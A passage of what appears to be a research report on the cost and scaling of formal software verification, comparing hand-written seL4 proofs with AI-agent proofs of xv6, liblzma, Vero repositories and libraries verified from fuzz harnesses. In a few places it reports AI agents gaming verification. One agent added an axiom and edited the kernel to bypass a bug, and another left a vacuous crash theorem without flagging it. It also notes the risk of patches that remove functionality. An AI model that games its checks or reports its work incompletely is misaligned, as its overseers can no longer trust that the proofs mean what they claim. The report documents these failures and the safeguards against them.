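The square law fits well within each project but fails badly across projects. The refinement theorem depends on 31 times as many definitions as the SAT solver theorem, so quadratic growth would make its proof about 940 times as long, but it is only three times as long. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the last three proofs use the seL4 invariants, whose lines are counted separately. Even with all 32,214 of those lines added, the refinement proof would be less than five times as long as the SAT solver proof.

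Evidence from other kernels is mixed. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser plots proof length against specification length for the six systems compared in the previous section, and draws sample quadratics through them without claiming that they are predictive. A quadratic through seL4 implies about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, while a straight line implies 57,000. The actual proof has 24,000, which supports the quadratic. The CertiKOS proof has 95,000 lines, far more than the 13,500 implied by the same quadratic and twice what the straight line implies. Heiser finds that proof surprisingly large and doesn't explain its size.

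CompCert fits the formula worst. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the compiler at 46,000 lines and 6 person-years. With seL4 as the reference, the formula predicts 423 person-years, about 70 times the actual effort, while linear growth would predict 92. For a program of 100,000 lines, the formula predicts about 28 person-years with CompCert as the reference and 2,000 with seL4. The article uses seL4 because it is the more conservative option. That is sensible for a funder who wants to avoid disappointment, but it makes 2,000 closer to a pessimistic estimate than to a central one.

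### Why the parts of a kernel multiply the work

The best argument for quadratic growth is that every function sharing some data must preserve every invariant about that data. With 100 functions and 20 invariants, there are 2,000 things to prove. If the program doubles in size, with twice as many functions and invariants, there are 8,000.

seL4 is an extreme example, since nearly every feature relies on data structures that other features modify. Its verifiers guessed that their effort was growing with the square of the kernel's size well before anyone measured it. They attributed this to the invariants, and thought that the refinement argument itself grew only linearly. When they added a feature with its own separate data, the work was roughly proportional to the size of the feature. For a feature entangled with the rest of the kernel, they expected work proportional to the feature's size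 times the kernel's.

This suggests a less drastic formula, in which only the work on invariants grows with the square of program size and the rest grows linearly. Invariants took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years that went into seL4's refinement proofs, leaving 4.6 for the rest. A program ten times as large as seL4 and equally entangled would then need 640 + 46, or about 690 person-years, which is a third of the standard estimate. At larger sizes, the squared part accounts for almost all of the effort.

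Concurrency can make a proof harder than the formula assumes. When two threads each take ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. A proof must show that no step of one thread can break what the other relies on, at any point where the two might interact, though it doesn't have to list every order. The single-core seL4 proof avoided most of this work, so we can't infer much from its person-years about the effort of verifying concurrent code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* overstates the problem when it attributes the lack of a proof for multicore seL4 to missing frameworks for reasoning about concurrency. The CertiKOS team had verified a concurrent kernel years earlier, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have now used such a framework on xv6. Still, nobody has a growth curve for concurrent systems comparable to the one for seL4.

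### What keeps growth closer to linear

Splitting a program into modules reduces proof effort because effort grows with the square of specification length. In a simplified calculation by Heiser, verifying a system as one piece takes effort V, and its specification is divided into k equal modules. Each module's specification is k times shorter, so verifying it takes V/k², and verifying all k modules takes V/k. Ten modules the size of seL4 would thus take 200 person-years instead of the 2,000 needed to verify them as one piece. If programs grow by adding modules of a fixed size, total effort grows linearly.

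The real saving is smaller, because each module needs a specification of what the other modules can rely on it to do, and together these specifications are longer than the original one. Someone also has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should. The method works only where the parts are largely independent. Heiser doubts that it would help with seL4, because the designers of a microkernel have already moved everything separable out of the kernel. This also makes seL4 a poor stand-in for ordinary software, much of which is easier to divide.

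CompCert shows how much dividing a program well can reduce proof effort. Its passes communicate only through intermediate versions of the program, so each could be proved separately. Applying Heiser's V/k to the 15 verified passes reduces the formula's estimate from 423 person-years to 28. The actual effort was 6 person-years, so modularity explains most of the gap but not all of it.

Legacy C code is often divided into modules, but a stray pointer in one module can overwrite data belonging to any other. The prover has to rule that out before relying on the boundary between them. The choice of language can reduce this work. For BilbyFS, a file system written in Cogent, Klein and colleagues did not need invariants about whether objects in memory overlap or pointers lead to valid objects. Cogent's type system requires the program to use each such object exactly once, and the compiler generates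 the proofs about memory. However, programmers have to write structures with circular references in C and verify them separately.

Reusing lemmas also slows the growth in proof effort, since a team proves each lemma only once. The integrity theorem in the table depends on more definitions than the invariants do, yet its own proof is a quarter as long, partly because it could build on the invariants already proved. A later section gives measured savings from reuse across libraries.

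If a prover checks only a fixed list of weaker properties, such as that every array access stays within bounds, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines. Proving memory safety comes closer to this than proving functional correctness does, but the work can still grow faster than the program, because showing that a pointer is valid may require an invariant about data that many functions share.

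Sometimes one specification can cover a whole class of tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean. Every translation had to preserve the meaning of the original, so the company could define correctness once and check each result automatically. People spent about two days on the project, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, and Theorem Labs argues that this kind of human oversight stays constant however large the program is. Using the 350-fold speed-up as the value of s would cut the 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines to under 6, but textbook statements are short and mostly separate, so the speed-up is a poor guide to a program whose functions share 80 invariants. If AI provers slow down as proofs become more interdependent, s will shrink as n grows, and effort will rise even faster than the square of n.

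## What AI agents spend to prove kernels and components

The formula in the previous section needs a value for how much AI speeds up proof writing. In 2026 several teams published measurements from real systems, including a whole operating system kernel and part of a widely used compression library. Most of them used AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results until they finish a task or run out of budget.

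### The proof loop

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, describe a simple version of the loop. Their system hands one lemma at a time to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and lets it choose its own approach:

1. The agent reads the source file to find the lemma's statement, the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas it might use.
2. It writes a complete proof into the file.
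3. A program around the agent, called a harness, runs the proof checker. The harness also rejects any attempt that skips a step, drops a lemma or assumes the goal as an axiom.
4. If the attempt fails, the harness returns the failing step, the error message and the goal that remains open. The agent then revises its proof, for up to 30 attempts in all.

With this loop, Claude proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core modules of Iris without human help. Iris is a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and an expert can spend hours or days on one of its harder lemmas. Its hand-written proofs have been public for years, so Claude may have seen some in training. But the loop also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean. In every case, the agent started from a correct statement that experts had already worked out.

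Larger proofs need more organisation. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) report that, in their work on this compression library, a typical session produced a few hundred proof steps before it filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Each agent therefore leaves a note for the next, and a coordinating agent assigns the work. A tool moves an open goal from a long proof into its own file so that several agents can work on one function at once. No proving agent may change a specification. If a goal is unprovable as stated, the agent explains why and proposes a fix, and a person decides whether to accept it.

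A proving agent processes far more text than the finished proof contains. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each tool call is a new request to the model, with the whole conversation so far as input. An agent that looks up a goal, edits a line and runs the checker therefore sends its history three times. The paper presents an agent that edits a proof as a tree, with the current goal attached to each step, so that it needs fewer lookups. On problems that both could solve, this agent made 3.9 to 8.9 times fewer tool calls than an agent from Amazon and cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less.

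### A Unix-like kernel in 102 days

The most complete cost record is for the proof of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich published the proof in September 2026 and extended it in October.

The main theorem describes what a user sees on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can only print `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program because memory has run out. The theorem also covers several other shell commands, combinations of them, and files that must survive a power cut. It can hold only if memory management, scheduling, the file system and the disk driver all work correctly, with eight processor cores running at once and power failing at any moment. The original seL4 proof covered one core with interrupts mostly off.

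In other respects the xv6 result is weaker than seL4's. It shows that any answer the system gives is permitted, but not that the system ever answers. It also does not show that one process cannot learn another's secrets, which the seL4 team proved for suitably configured systems. Finally, it assumes that processor cores see one another's writes in a stricter order than the RISC-V standard requires.

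xv6 is closer to legacy software than seL4 was, because nobody designed it for verification. Apart from fixing bugs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little, mostly removing or tightening features that help students debug their own kernels. Still, it is a small and well-documented program, and Kaashoek is one of its authors.

The transcripts record 492 agent sessions, which launched 2,765 sub-agent runs. Claude was active for 2,153 hours, with up to eight sessions running at once. The two authors typed 6,058 prompts. The agents took in 174.3 billion tokens, or about 350,000 per tool call, and produced 235.3 million. A token is about three quarters of a word. These figures are slightly low because Claude Code deletes old transcripts by default and about 9 percent of the sessions are missing.

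The length of a proof predicted effort fairly well when people wrote proofs by hand, but it is a poor guide when agents write them. The agents wrote 1.27 million lines of Rocq, which would be 84 person-years of work at the seL4 team's pace of 15,000 lines per person-year. But agents will spell out steps that a person would leave to automation, and the researchers encouraged this because it makes proofs faster to check. When an agent later translated the development into Lean, the result was about half as long.

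### What the people did

Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many told an agent to finish a named proof. The long ones mostly specified design decisions. Agents readily proved a function correct once it had a clear specification, but they were bad at inventing abstractions. In the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of the raw bytes on disk, until the specifications became too unwieldy to use in proofs. The researchers made them introduce abstractions for files, directories and directory trees, and the agents could then complete the proofs.

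Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to its goal. The authors then threw the work away and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the proof, including the file system's crash recovery, took three rounds of this. The authors think the underlying problem was that they had not yet understood what they were asking for. The failed attempts were useful because they showed cheaply where a specification was wrong.

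Agents also took shortcuts that a person had to catch. One agent got stuck on a function with a bug it hadn't noticed, so it edited the kernel and added an axiom to get around the problem. Another agent wrote in its notes that the theorem about crashes was empty because it assumed a fresh disk after every reboot. The authors hadn't read that far, and found out only when they asked whether all the projects were complete and the agent answered that this one wasn't. The checker could not have caught this, since the theorem was true as stated.

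### The price of the xv6 proof

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for flat-fee Claude subscriptions. The list price, meaning the cost of the same use at the provider's published rate per token, is much higher. They also rented several cloud machines but don't say how much they paid for them.

The following estimate is a calculation from the token counts, with assumed prices. Of the input, 171.8 billion tokens came from a cache of text the model had recently processed, which providers sell at a discount, and 2.5 billion were fresh. Let p be the price in dollars of a million fresh input tokens. Suppose that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, and an output token five times as much. Counting in millions of tokens, the total is

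> p × (2,500 + 0.1 × 171,800 + 5 × 235.3) ≈ 20,900 × p

| Assumed price per million fresh input tokens | xv6 at list price |
|---|---|
| $3 | $63,000 |
| $5 | $104,000 |
| $10 | $209,000 |

The right row depends on the mix of models. The team used Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to run large changes and the less capable Opus and Sonnet for single tasks, but did not break down the tokens by model. If we take the middle row as a central guess, the list price is about 35 times what the team paid. If the missing sessions were typical, the list price rises to roughly $115,000.

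Cached input makes up more than four fifths of the total, and the text the agents wrote, including proofs, makes up about 6 percent. Without the cache discount, the middle estimate would be around $880,000. Better bookkeeping, such as Xu and colleagues' tree, could therefore save more than a model that wrote shorter proofs.

Someone who wants to verify a single small kernel can expect to pay about the subscription price. For hundreds of kernels, it is safer to budget at list price, because verifying one already took several of Anthropic's "Max 20x" plans, and a provider has little reason to keep selling computation in bulk at 3 percent of its published rate.

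The authors' time probably cost far more than the subscriptions. They did not report their hours, but 102 days contain about 73 working days, so two people working full time would have spent 146 working days, or 0.66 person-years. This is plausible because the 6,058 prompts would have taken about 126 eight-hour days if reading an agent's results and deciding on the next prompt took ten minutes on average. At the $139,000 per person-year implied by seL4's accounts, 0.66 person-years would have cost about $92,000.

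Adding the list price gives $196,000, or $29 per line of xv6, compared with $362 per line for seL4. Both per-line figures include building the framework as well as the proof. The xv6 figure would rise to $56 with tokens at $10 per million and salaries of $250,000, or fall to $14 with subscriptions and the lower salary.

The saving in human time is also large. The seL4 proof and its tools took 20.5 person-years. Scaled to the size of xv6, that is 12 person-years if effort grows with the square of program size, and 16 if it grows linearly. Compared with 0.66 person-years, either figure implies a speed-up of about 20. The speed-up can't be credited to AI alone, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had already verified several file systems and could build on Iris and an existing model of the processor. A team without that experience would probably have spent longer in the unproductive spirals.

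### Part of a compression library

liblzma is the library behind the xz compression tools, and much of the world's software depends on it. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in it, but through the machinery for building and releasing the library, so proofs about its C code would not have stopped the attack. Shlyakhtun and colleagues set out to rule out memory errors in the code that unpacks compressed data. They proved 22 functions of the decoder and five supporting ones. The largest, `lzma_decode`, took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days.

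For each function, they proved that it is memory-safe and that any result it returns agrees with a mathematical model, provided its caller meets certain conditions. They did not prove that the functions always finish, and they assumed that memory allocation works. The proofs also exposed a case in which the original code adds zero to a null pointer, which the C standard does not define. The theorem for that function excludes this case.

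The proofs apply to a modified copy of liblzma. The team rewrote parts of the original C that its tools could not handle, including `goto` and a loop that a `switch` statement can enter halfway through. Someone would still have to show that the copy behaves like the original. Although liblzma is production code, it was among the easier candidates. The team rejected SQLite, the programming language Lua and the compression library Brotli because they were too large or relied on unsupported features.

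Most of the handwritten proof text belongs to `lzma_decode`, which has 338 lines of C and a proof of 183,268 lines. The source is short because it uses macros, abbreviations that the compiler expands. One macro, which saves the decoder's state, appears 32 times after expansion and makes up about 65 percent of the compiled function. The main proof has 37.5 lines per statement of expanded code, compared with 38.3 for a function with less than a twentieth as many statements. At least for these two functions, proof length grew in proportion to the number of statements, not with its square.

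Repetition also lengthened the proof. About 42 percent of the lines in its separately proved parts belong to passages that recur word for word. The agents wrote out one 18-part argument 63 times, where a person would probably have turned it into a lemma.

Shlyakhtun and colleagues could not report the cost. They paid for part of the work through subscriptions and the rest by the token, and they did not have the logs needed to total the charges, the agents' active hours or the time people spent on review. Their 1,595 sessions can't be converted to a cost at xv6's rate per session, because sessions in one project may be much longer than in the other.

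### Success rates on seL4's theorems

Several teams have tested models on seL4 by removing the proofs of existing theorems and asking the models to supply them. GPT-4 set the earlier record, proving 27 percent of 340 selected theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. That model proved 51.7 percent of 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof.

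The system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved 77.6 percent of a different selection of seL4 theorems. A small model suggests one proof step at a time. Conventional tools repair steps that the checker rejects, discard approaches for which they find a counterexample, and try to finish the proof when the search stalls. The system cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 percent on average.

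A success rate of 77.6 percent does not mean that AI could have done that share of the work on seL4. The remaining theorems are probably harder, and nearly 40 percent of the theorems in one earlier benchmark had one-line proofs. More importantly, the model is given finished definitions, lemmas and invariants, and invariants took more than half the effort of seL4's refinement proofs. However, both teams used small models without the long trial and error of a coding agent. The results on Iris and xv6 suggest that the best agents of 2026 would do better on the same theorems.

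### The price of a completed repository

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) give actual prices in *Vero*. They translated 43 code repositories into Lean, 30 from Python and the rest from languages used for verification, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. It proved 2,362 specifications and completed 27 repositories, at a total cost of $2,865. Dividing that cost gives $1.21 per proved specification and $106 per completed repository, with the failed attempts included. The other agents cost less to run but finished so little that their results were more expensive:

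| Agent | Total cost | Repositories completed | Cost per completed repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | $2,865 | 27 | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,983 | 8 | $248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $633 | 2 | $317 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | $928 | 2 | $464 |

The last column is a calculation. Some of the gap comes from the time limit, since both Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out.

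The price per specification is a poor guide to the price of a whole system. GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the specifications but completed only 63 percent of the repositories, because the unproved specifications tend to depend on a shared invariant that the agent never found. The clearest example is a small savings contract for a blockchain. In both this test and a second one with the code supplied, every agent proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed the same six. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, while the six concern every state the blockchain can reach and so need an invariant that holds across any sequence of calls. Such invariants also took most of the work in seL4, and they were where Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to intervene.

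Vero's task is easier in one respect than verifying legacy code, because the agent writes its own implementation and can replace an efficient algorithm with a simple one that is easier to prove. Ye and colleagues found five such cases, in which the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original algorithm.

### An estimate of $0.9 to $1.8 million for seL4

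In a July 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues estimate that having an AI agent prove seL4 would cost $0.9 to $1.8 million. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the project, or 140,000 including those the team revised or replaced over the years. They multiply these counts by $12.60, the average cost per problem reported for another agent, AxProverBase, across several benchmarks.

If this were right, AI would save almost nothing on proof writing, because the 11 person-years people spent on seL4's refinement proofs cost about $1.5 million at the same $139,000 per year.

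But the price comes from a different kind of problem. Xu and colleagues introduce it alongside the cost of solving university-level competition mathematics, and warn that program verification may be more expensive. It could equally be cheaper, since many of seL4's theorems have short proofs. The answer depends almost entirely on which price one borrows:

| Source of the price | Price per problem | 70,000 goals | 140,000 goals |
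|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on Vero, per proved specification | $1.21 | $85,000 | $169,000 |
| AxProverBase, several benchmarks | $12.60 | $882,000 | $1.8 million |
| Aleph, a stronger prover, on competition mathematics | $68 | $4.8 million | $9.5 million |

The number of goals is uncertain too. He et al. count only about 20,000 theorems and lemmas in seL4. Proving them at $12.60 each would cost about $252,000.

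xv6 offers a better check, because it is a kernel of similar size for which the whole bill is known. Its list price of roughly $63,000 to $209,000 includes the false starts and the search for invariants, which a price per goal leaves out. On that evidence, $0.9 million is probably several times too high for the agents of late 2026.

### A type system and a VPN handshake

Move is a programming language for blockchain contracts. Its compiler includes a borrow checker, which rejects programs that could misuse references to data. In *Move*, Sergey (2026) announced a formal treatment of this checker in March of that year. It has 39,000 lines of Lean and took about a month to produce with AI assistance. In a presentation, Lean's developers put the time at 27 working days and estimate that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. At 21 working days per month, AI made the work about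 four to five times faster.

Claude repaired broken proofs, applied known patterns to new cases and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas, and the part about function calls alone took two days. The speed-up is much smaller than the one calculated for xv6, but the baselines differ. Sergey's project is compared with a forecast of how long the same task would have taken by hand, while xv6 is compared with another team's kernel.

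The Move proof covers the design of the checker, not the compiler that programmers use. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team also wrote an executable version of the checker and tested it against the production compiler.

The xv6, liblzma and Move teams all published after they had succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed and went unreported. A project on WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private network connections, should be more informative because its organisers announced the target in advance. Galois' *High Voltage* describes how Galois and Math, Inc., with funding from the research organisation RAND, will try to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up a WireGuard connection. Galois is using Rocq with the same C verification tools as the liblzma team, and Math, Inc. is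 using Lean. They promise either a proof of memory safety and correctness or a detailed account of what stopped them. In August 2026 the project's page listed no results, and neither company appears to have published any since.

The table below sets these projects beside the hand-written seL4 proof. A dash means that the sources used here give no figure.

| Project | Size | Property proved | AI cost | Human time |
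|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness of the C code | None | 22.7 person-years, including design and tools |
| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Permitted console output and kernel safety, for the compiled code | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud machines; about $104,000 at assumed list prices | Two people over 102 days, or about 0.66 person-years if full time |
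| liblzma (Shlyakhtun and colleagues) | 27 functions, over 750 lines of C | Memory safety and partial correctness of each function | Not recorded | Not recorded; 70 days elapsed for the largest function |
| seL4 theorems (He and colleagues) | Up to 77.6% of a benchmark | Existing theorems, one at a time | – | 71.1% less expert effort |
| Vero (Ye and colleagues) | 27 of 43 repositories completed | All listed specifications, for new code in Lean | $2,865, or $106 per completed repository | Hours to a few days to prepare each repository |
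| Move borrow checker (Sergey) | 39,000 lines of Lean | Soundness of the type system's design | – | 27 working days |
| WireGuard handshake (Galois) | About 1,200 lines of C | Planned: memory safety and protocol correctness | No results yet | No results yet |

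## Proving 123 open-source libraries and Signal's code

The xv6 and liblzma teams each spent months on one program and wrote specifications for its parts. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind the lf-lean translation, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They could cover so many because they generated the specifications from the libraries' existing tests. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Nickolai Zeldovich of the xv6 team co-wrote the report. Nineteen days later, Google DeepMind published a proof about the code of the messaging service Signal. It covers only one library but establishes far more about it.

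### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. A library doesn't run on its own, so its developers write a fuzz harness, a short function that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, continuously fuzzes open-source software, so many important libraries already have a harness. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Verify, Anthropic and Theorem's system, turns a harness into a theorem.

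cJSON, a C library that reads and writes the data format JSON, is a simple example. In outline, its harness works like this:

```
test(data, size):
    stop unless data starts with four 0/1 flags and ends with a zero byte
    json = parse the text after the flags
    stop if parsing failed
    print json back as text, in the format the flags select
    if the first flag is 1, strip spaces and comments from a copy of the text
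    free all the memory
```

A fuzzer runs this function on one input after another. OSS-Verify instead tries to establish that no input can make it crash:

1. A compiler builds the harness, cJSON and the standard C library into a single program for RISC-V processors. It also adds checks that stop the program when something illegal happens.
2. The system combines this program with Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
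3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The system then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem amounts to this:

> The program exits normally, without violating memory safety or failing an assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout in the model and every response the modelled operating system can give.

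The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The theorem is stronger in one respect than those for xv6 and liblzma, because it guarantees that the program exits normally and therefore doesn't run forever. The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it requires regenerating the theorem and redoing the proof.

The theorem would be much weaker without the checks from step 1, because a C program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually carries on with a wrong value instead of crashing. Two tools add the checks. AddressSanitizer stops the program at such a read, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops it at many operations whose result the C standard leaves undefined. But AddressSanitizer normally misses an overflow from one field of a data structure into the next, so the theorem rules out that error only if it would lead to a crash.

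Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails shows that the library restores every input below the limit, which is part of functional correctness. In these cases, a test the developers wrote years earlier serves as a useful specification.

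### Why a small parser needs 630,000 lines of proof

The cJSON proof has about 630,000 lines of Rocq for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. The ratio for seL4 is 19, even though its theorem is far more demanding. Lim and colleagues count 4,002 lines in the core of cJSON, so the 391 are presumably the part that the harness reaches.

Much of the proof is about code that the developers of cJSON did not write. cJSON calls C library functions to read and print numbers such as 6.02e23, and these functions contain intricate arithmetic. The program also includes start-up code and a memory allocator, and a mistake in any of this code could make it crash. A proof about C source code could assume that these functions behave as documented, but a proof about the whole compiled program has to include them.

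Proofs about machine code are also long because compilation breaks each C statement into several instructions and discards the types and variable names. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It puts the total at about 180 million lines. The 123 libraries have 239 entry points, so the average is about 750,000 lines per entry point, and some proofs must be much longer than the typical one.

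The whole collection is more than a thousand times as long as seL4's handwritten refinement proofs. According to Lim and colleagues, its trusted base consists of the harness, the theorem's statement, the models of the processor and operating system, Rocq, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that Rocq depends on. The models are the same for every library, so reviewers need to check them only once.

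### Hundreds of bugs, and the rules for patching them

OSS-Verify uncovered hundreds of bugs in code that fuzzers had been testing continuously. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, as well as logic errors. An attempt to prove that a memory access stays in bounds fails on the case where it doesn't, and that case shows how to trigger the bug. The seL4 proof uncovered bugs in much the same way.

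An AI that is allowed to edit the program it has to verify can cheat by removing functionality. For example, a version of cJSON that rejected every input would never crash, and the proof of that would be short. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

Users who know which inputs a patch affects can also tell whether they are safe without it. Suppose Claude has proved that the patched library never crashes, and that the original behaves identically for every input outside a set A. Then the original can't crash outside A either. If A contains only inputs larger than 50 MB, a company that never accepts such files is safe from crashes along the route the harness tests before it installs the patch. Everyone else depends on the library's maintainers to accept the fix.

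Anthropic also tried the method with richer specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. A standard like this independently describes what the code should do, but most legacy software has no such document.

### A rough price, and how much reuse could save

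The xv6 proof gives a rough price per line for estimating what these proofs cost. The previous section's central estimate was $104,000 at list price for 1.27 million lines of Rocq, or about 8 cents per line. At that rate, the cJSON proof would cost about $52,000 and all 180 million lines about $15 million. The low and high estimates for xv6 give ranges of $31,000 to $104,000 for cJSON and $9 million to $30 million for the whole collection.

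These figures could easily be several times too high. The researchers discarded a lot of the xv6 agents' work while they settled the specifications, whereas OSS-Verify generates its specifications automatically. Long passages about the C library may also recur in many proofs, and copying text takes an agent far fewer tokens than working out a new proof. On the other hand, this calculation leaves out the tokens used in attempts that ended without a proof.

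The cost for later libraries depends on how much of a proof can be reused. Let F be the cost of proving the code that all the programs share, and U the average cost of proving the code particular to one entry point. Then for N entry points:

> cost without reuse = N(F + U)  
> cost with reuse = F + NU

Suppose U is a tenth of the cost of each proof. Proving 239 entry points separately would cost as much as 239 whole proofs, but proving the shared code only once would reduce that to about 25, nearly a tenfold saving. Once someone had proved the shared code, the cost of the cJSON proof would fall from $52,000 to about $5,200. If U were half the cost of each proof, reuse would only halve the total.

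Reuse can't reduce the cost per entry point below U, but a better model can. A model that needs half as many tokens halves both F and U, so the savings from reuse and from a better model multiply. With both the tenfold saving and a model that used a quarter of the tokens, the central estimate for the collection would drop from $15 million to less than $400,000.

Reusing proofs about machine code is harder than the formula suggests. The C library's functions sit at different addresses in different programs, so a lemma about a function must hold at any address. Compilers also merge small functions into the code that calls them, leaving no separate function for a lemma to describe. Lim and colleagues list reuse across shared dependencies, along with lower token use, among the improvements the approach still needs. Theorem's price for OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, and its forecast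 for the software collection Nix depend on such savings, and a later section examines both.

### One route through each library

"Verified library" would be a misleading name for any of the 123. The harness calls certain functions in a fixed order, and the theorem covers only programs that do the same. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a data source and calls a function that works roughly like this:

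```
read(h, buf, len):
    if h.pos >= h.cap: return 0
    if len > h.cap: len = h.cap
    copy len bytes from h.data + h.pos to buf
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

Here `h.cap` is the total number of bytes and `h.pos` is how many the program has already read. The third line mistakenly limits `len` to the total, although only `h.cap` − `h.pos` bytes remain. Suppose the source has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first call works correctly and moves `h.pos` to 40. The second call passes the test, since 40 is less than 64, and copies the bytes at positions 40 to 79, the last 16 of which are beyond the end of the data.

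The harness in this example opens the source, reads once and closes it. Because `h.pos` is 0 for that read, the faulty limit happens to be right, and OSS-Verify can prove that the harness never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. An ordinary program that reads twice can still go out of bounds.

To see how much real harnesses leave out, Lim and colleagues examined the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. They set aside three, among them OpenSSL, which has more than 2,000 public functions (those that other programs can call). For the other 29, they measured the share of each library's public functions that appear in its harness. The share averaged 22.1 percent and was 6.5 percent for cJSON.

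| Library | What it does | Lines of core code | Public functions in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | Writes GIF images | 1,760 | 100% |
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | 4,002 | 6.5% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 5,871 | 33.3% |
| zlib | Compression | 17,445 | 58.0% |
| libpcap | Captures network traffic | 46,453 | 9.4% |
| zstd | Compression | 50,891 | 30.3% |
| varnish | Web cache | 120,139 | 0.7% |
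| leptonica | Image processing | 144,883 | 10.2% |

These percentages understate how much code the proofs cover. They leave out functions that the harness reaches only through other functions, and two of the 29 score zero although their harnesses test something. Developers also tend to choose the most exposed functions for fuzzing. Most of the functions missing from cJSON's harness build or edit data inside a program, while an attacker is more likely to send a malicious file, which goes through the parser. A proof about the parser is therefore worth more than 6.5 percent of a proof about the whole library. But even 100 percent wouldn't mean full coverage, because the harness might call every function in only one order.

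The larger libraries fare worse. Lim and colleagues' figures average 34 percent for the 16 libraries with fewer than 20,000 lines and 7 percent for the 13 larger ones. OSS-Verify's success with libraries of more than 100,000 lines doesn't contradict the quadratic formula for proof effort, since each proof covers only a small part of the library's code. The cost of a proof may grow quite slowly with the size of a library if the harness covers less and less of it.

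Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legal use of a library. Their harness for the example above reads its input as a list of open, read and close instructions in any order, and skips any that would break the library's rules. Across the 29 libraries, such harnesses raise the average share of public functions covered from 22.1 to 89.3 percent. Testing with them has exposed new bugs.

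Proving them is harder because calls can come in any number and order, so the prover can't just follow the program from start to finish. It needs an invariant that holds between calls, which in the example is `h.pos` ≤ `h.cap`. In the corrected function, `len` is at most `h.cap` − `h.pos`, so `h.pos` + `len` is at most `h.cap` and each call preserves the invariant. A real library needs invariants about linked structures in memory and about which part of the program owns each buffer. The agents in Vero failed on such invariants, which fuzz harnesses largely avoid. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as challenges for other teams to prove.

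### Signal's protocol, down to the instructions

The abstract of Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describes a proof about libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. A fuzz test would be of little help in specifying this library. A version of libsignal that sent every message unencrypted might never crash, and it would pass a theorem of the OSS-Verify kind. The DeepMind team proved properties that concern secrecy itself:

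- Handshake secrecy means that when two people start a conversation, nobody else learns the key they agree on.
- Authentication means that each of them is really talking to the other.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft.

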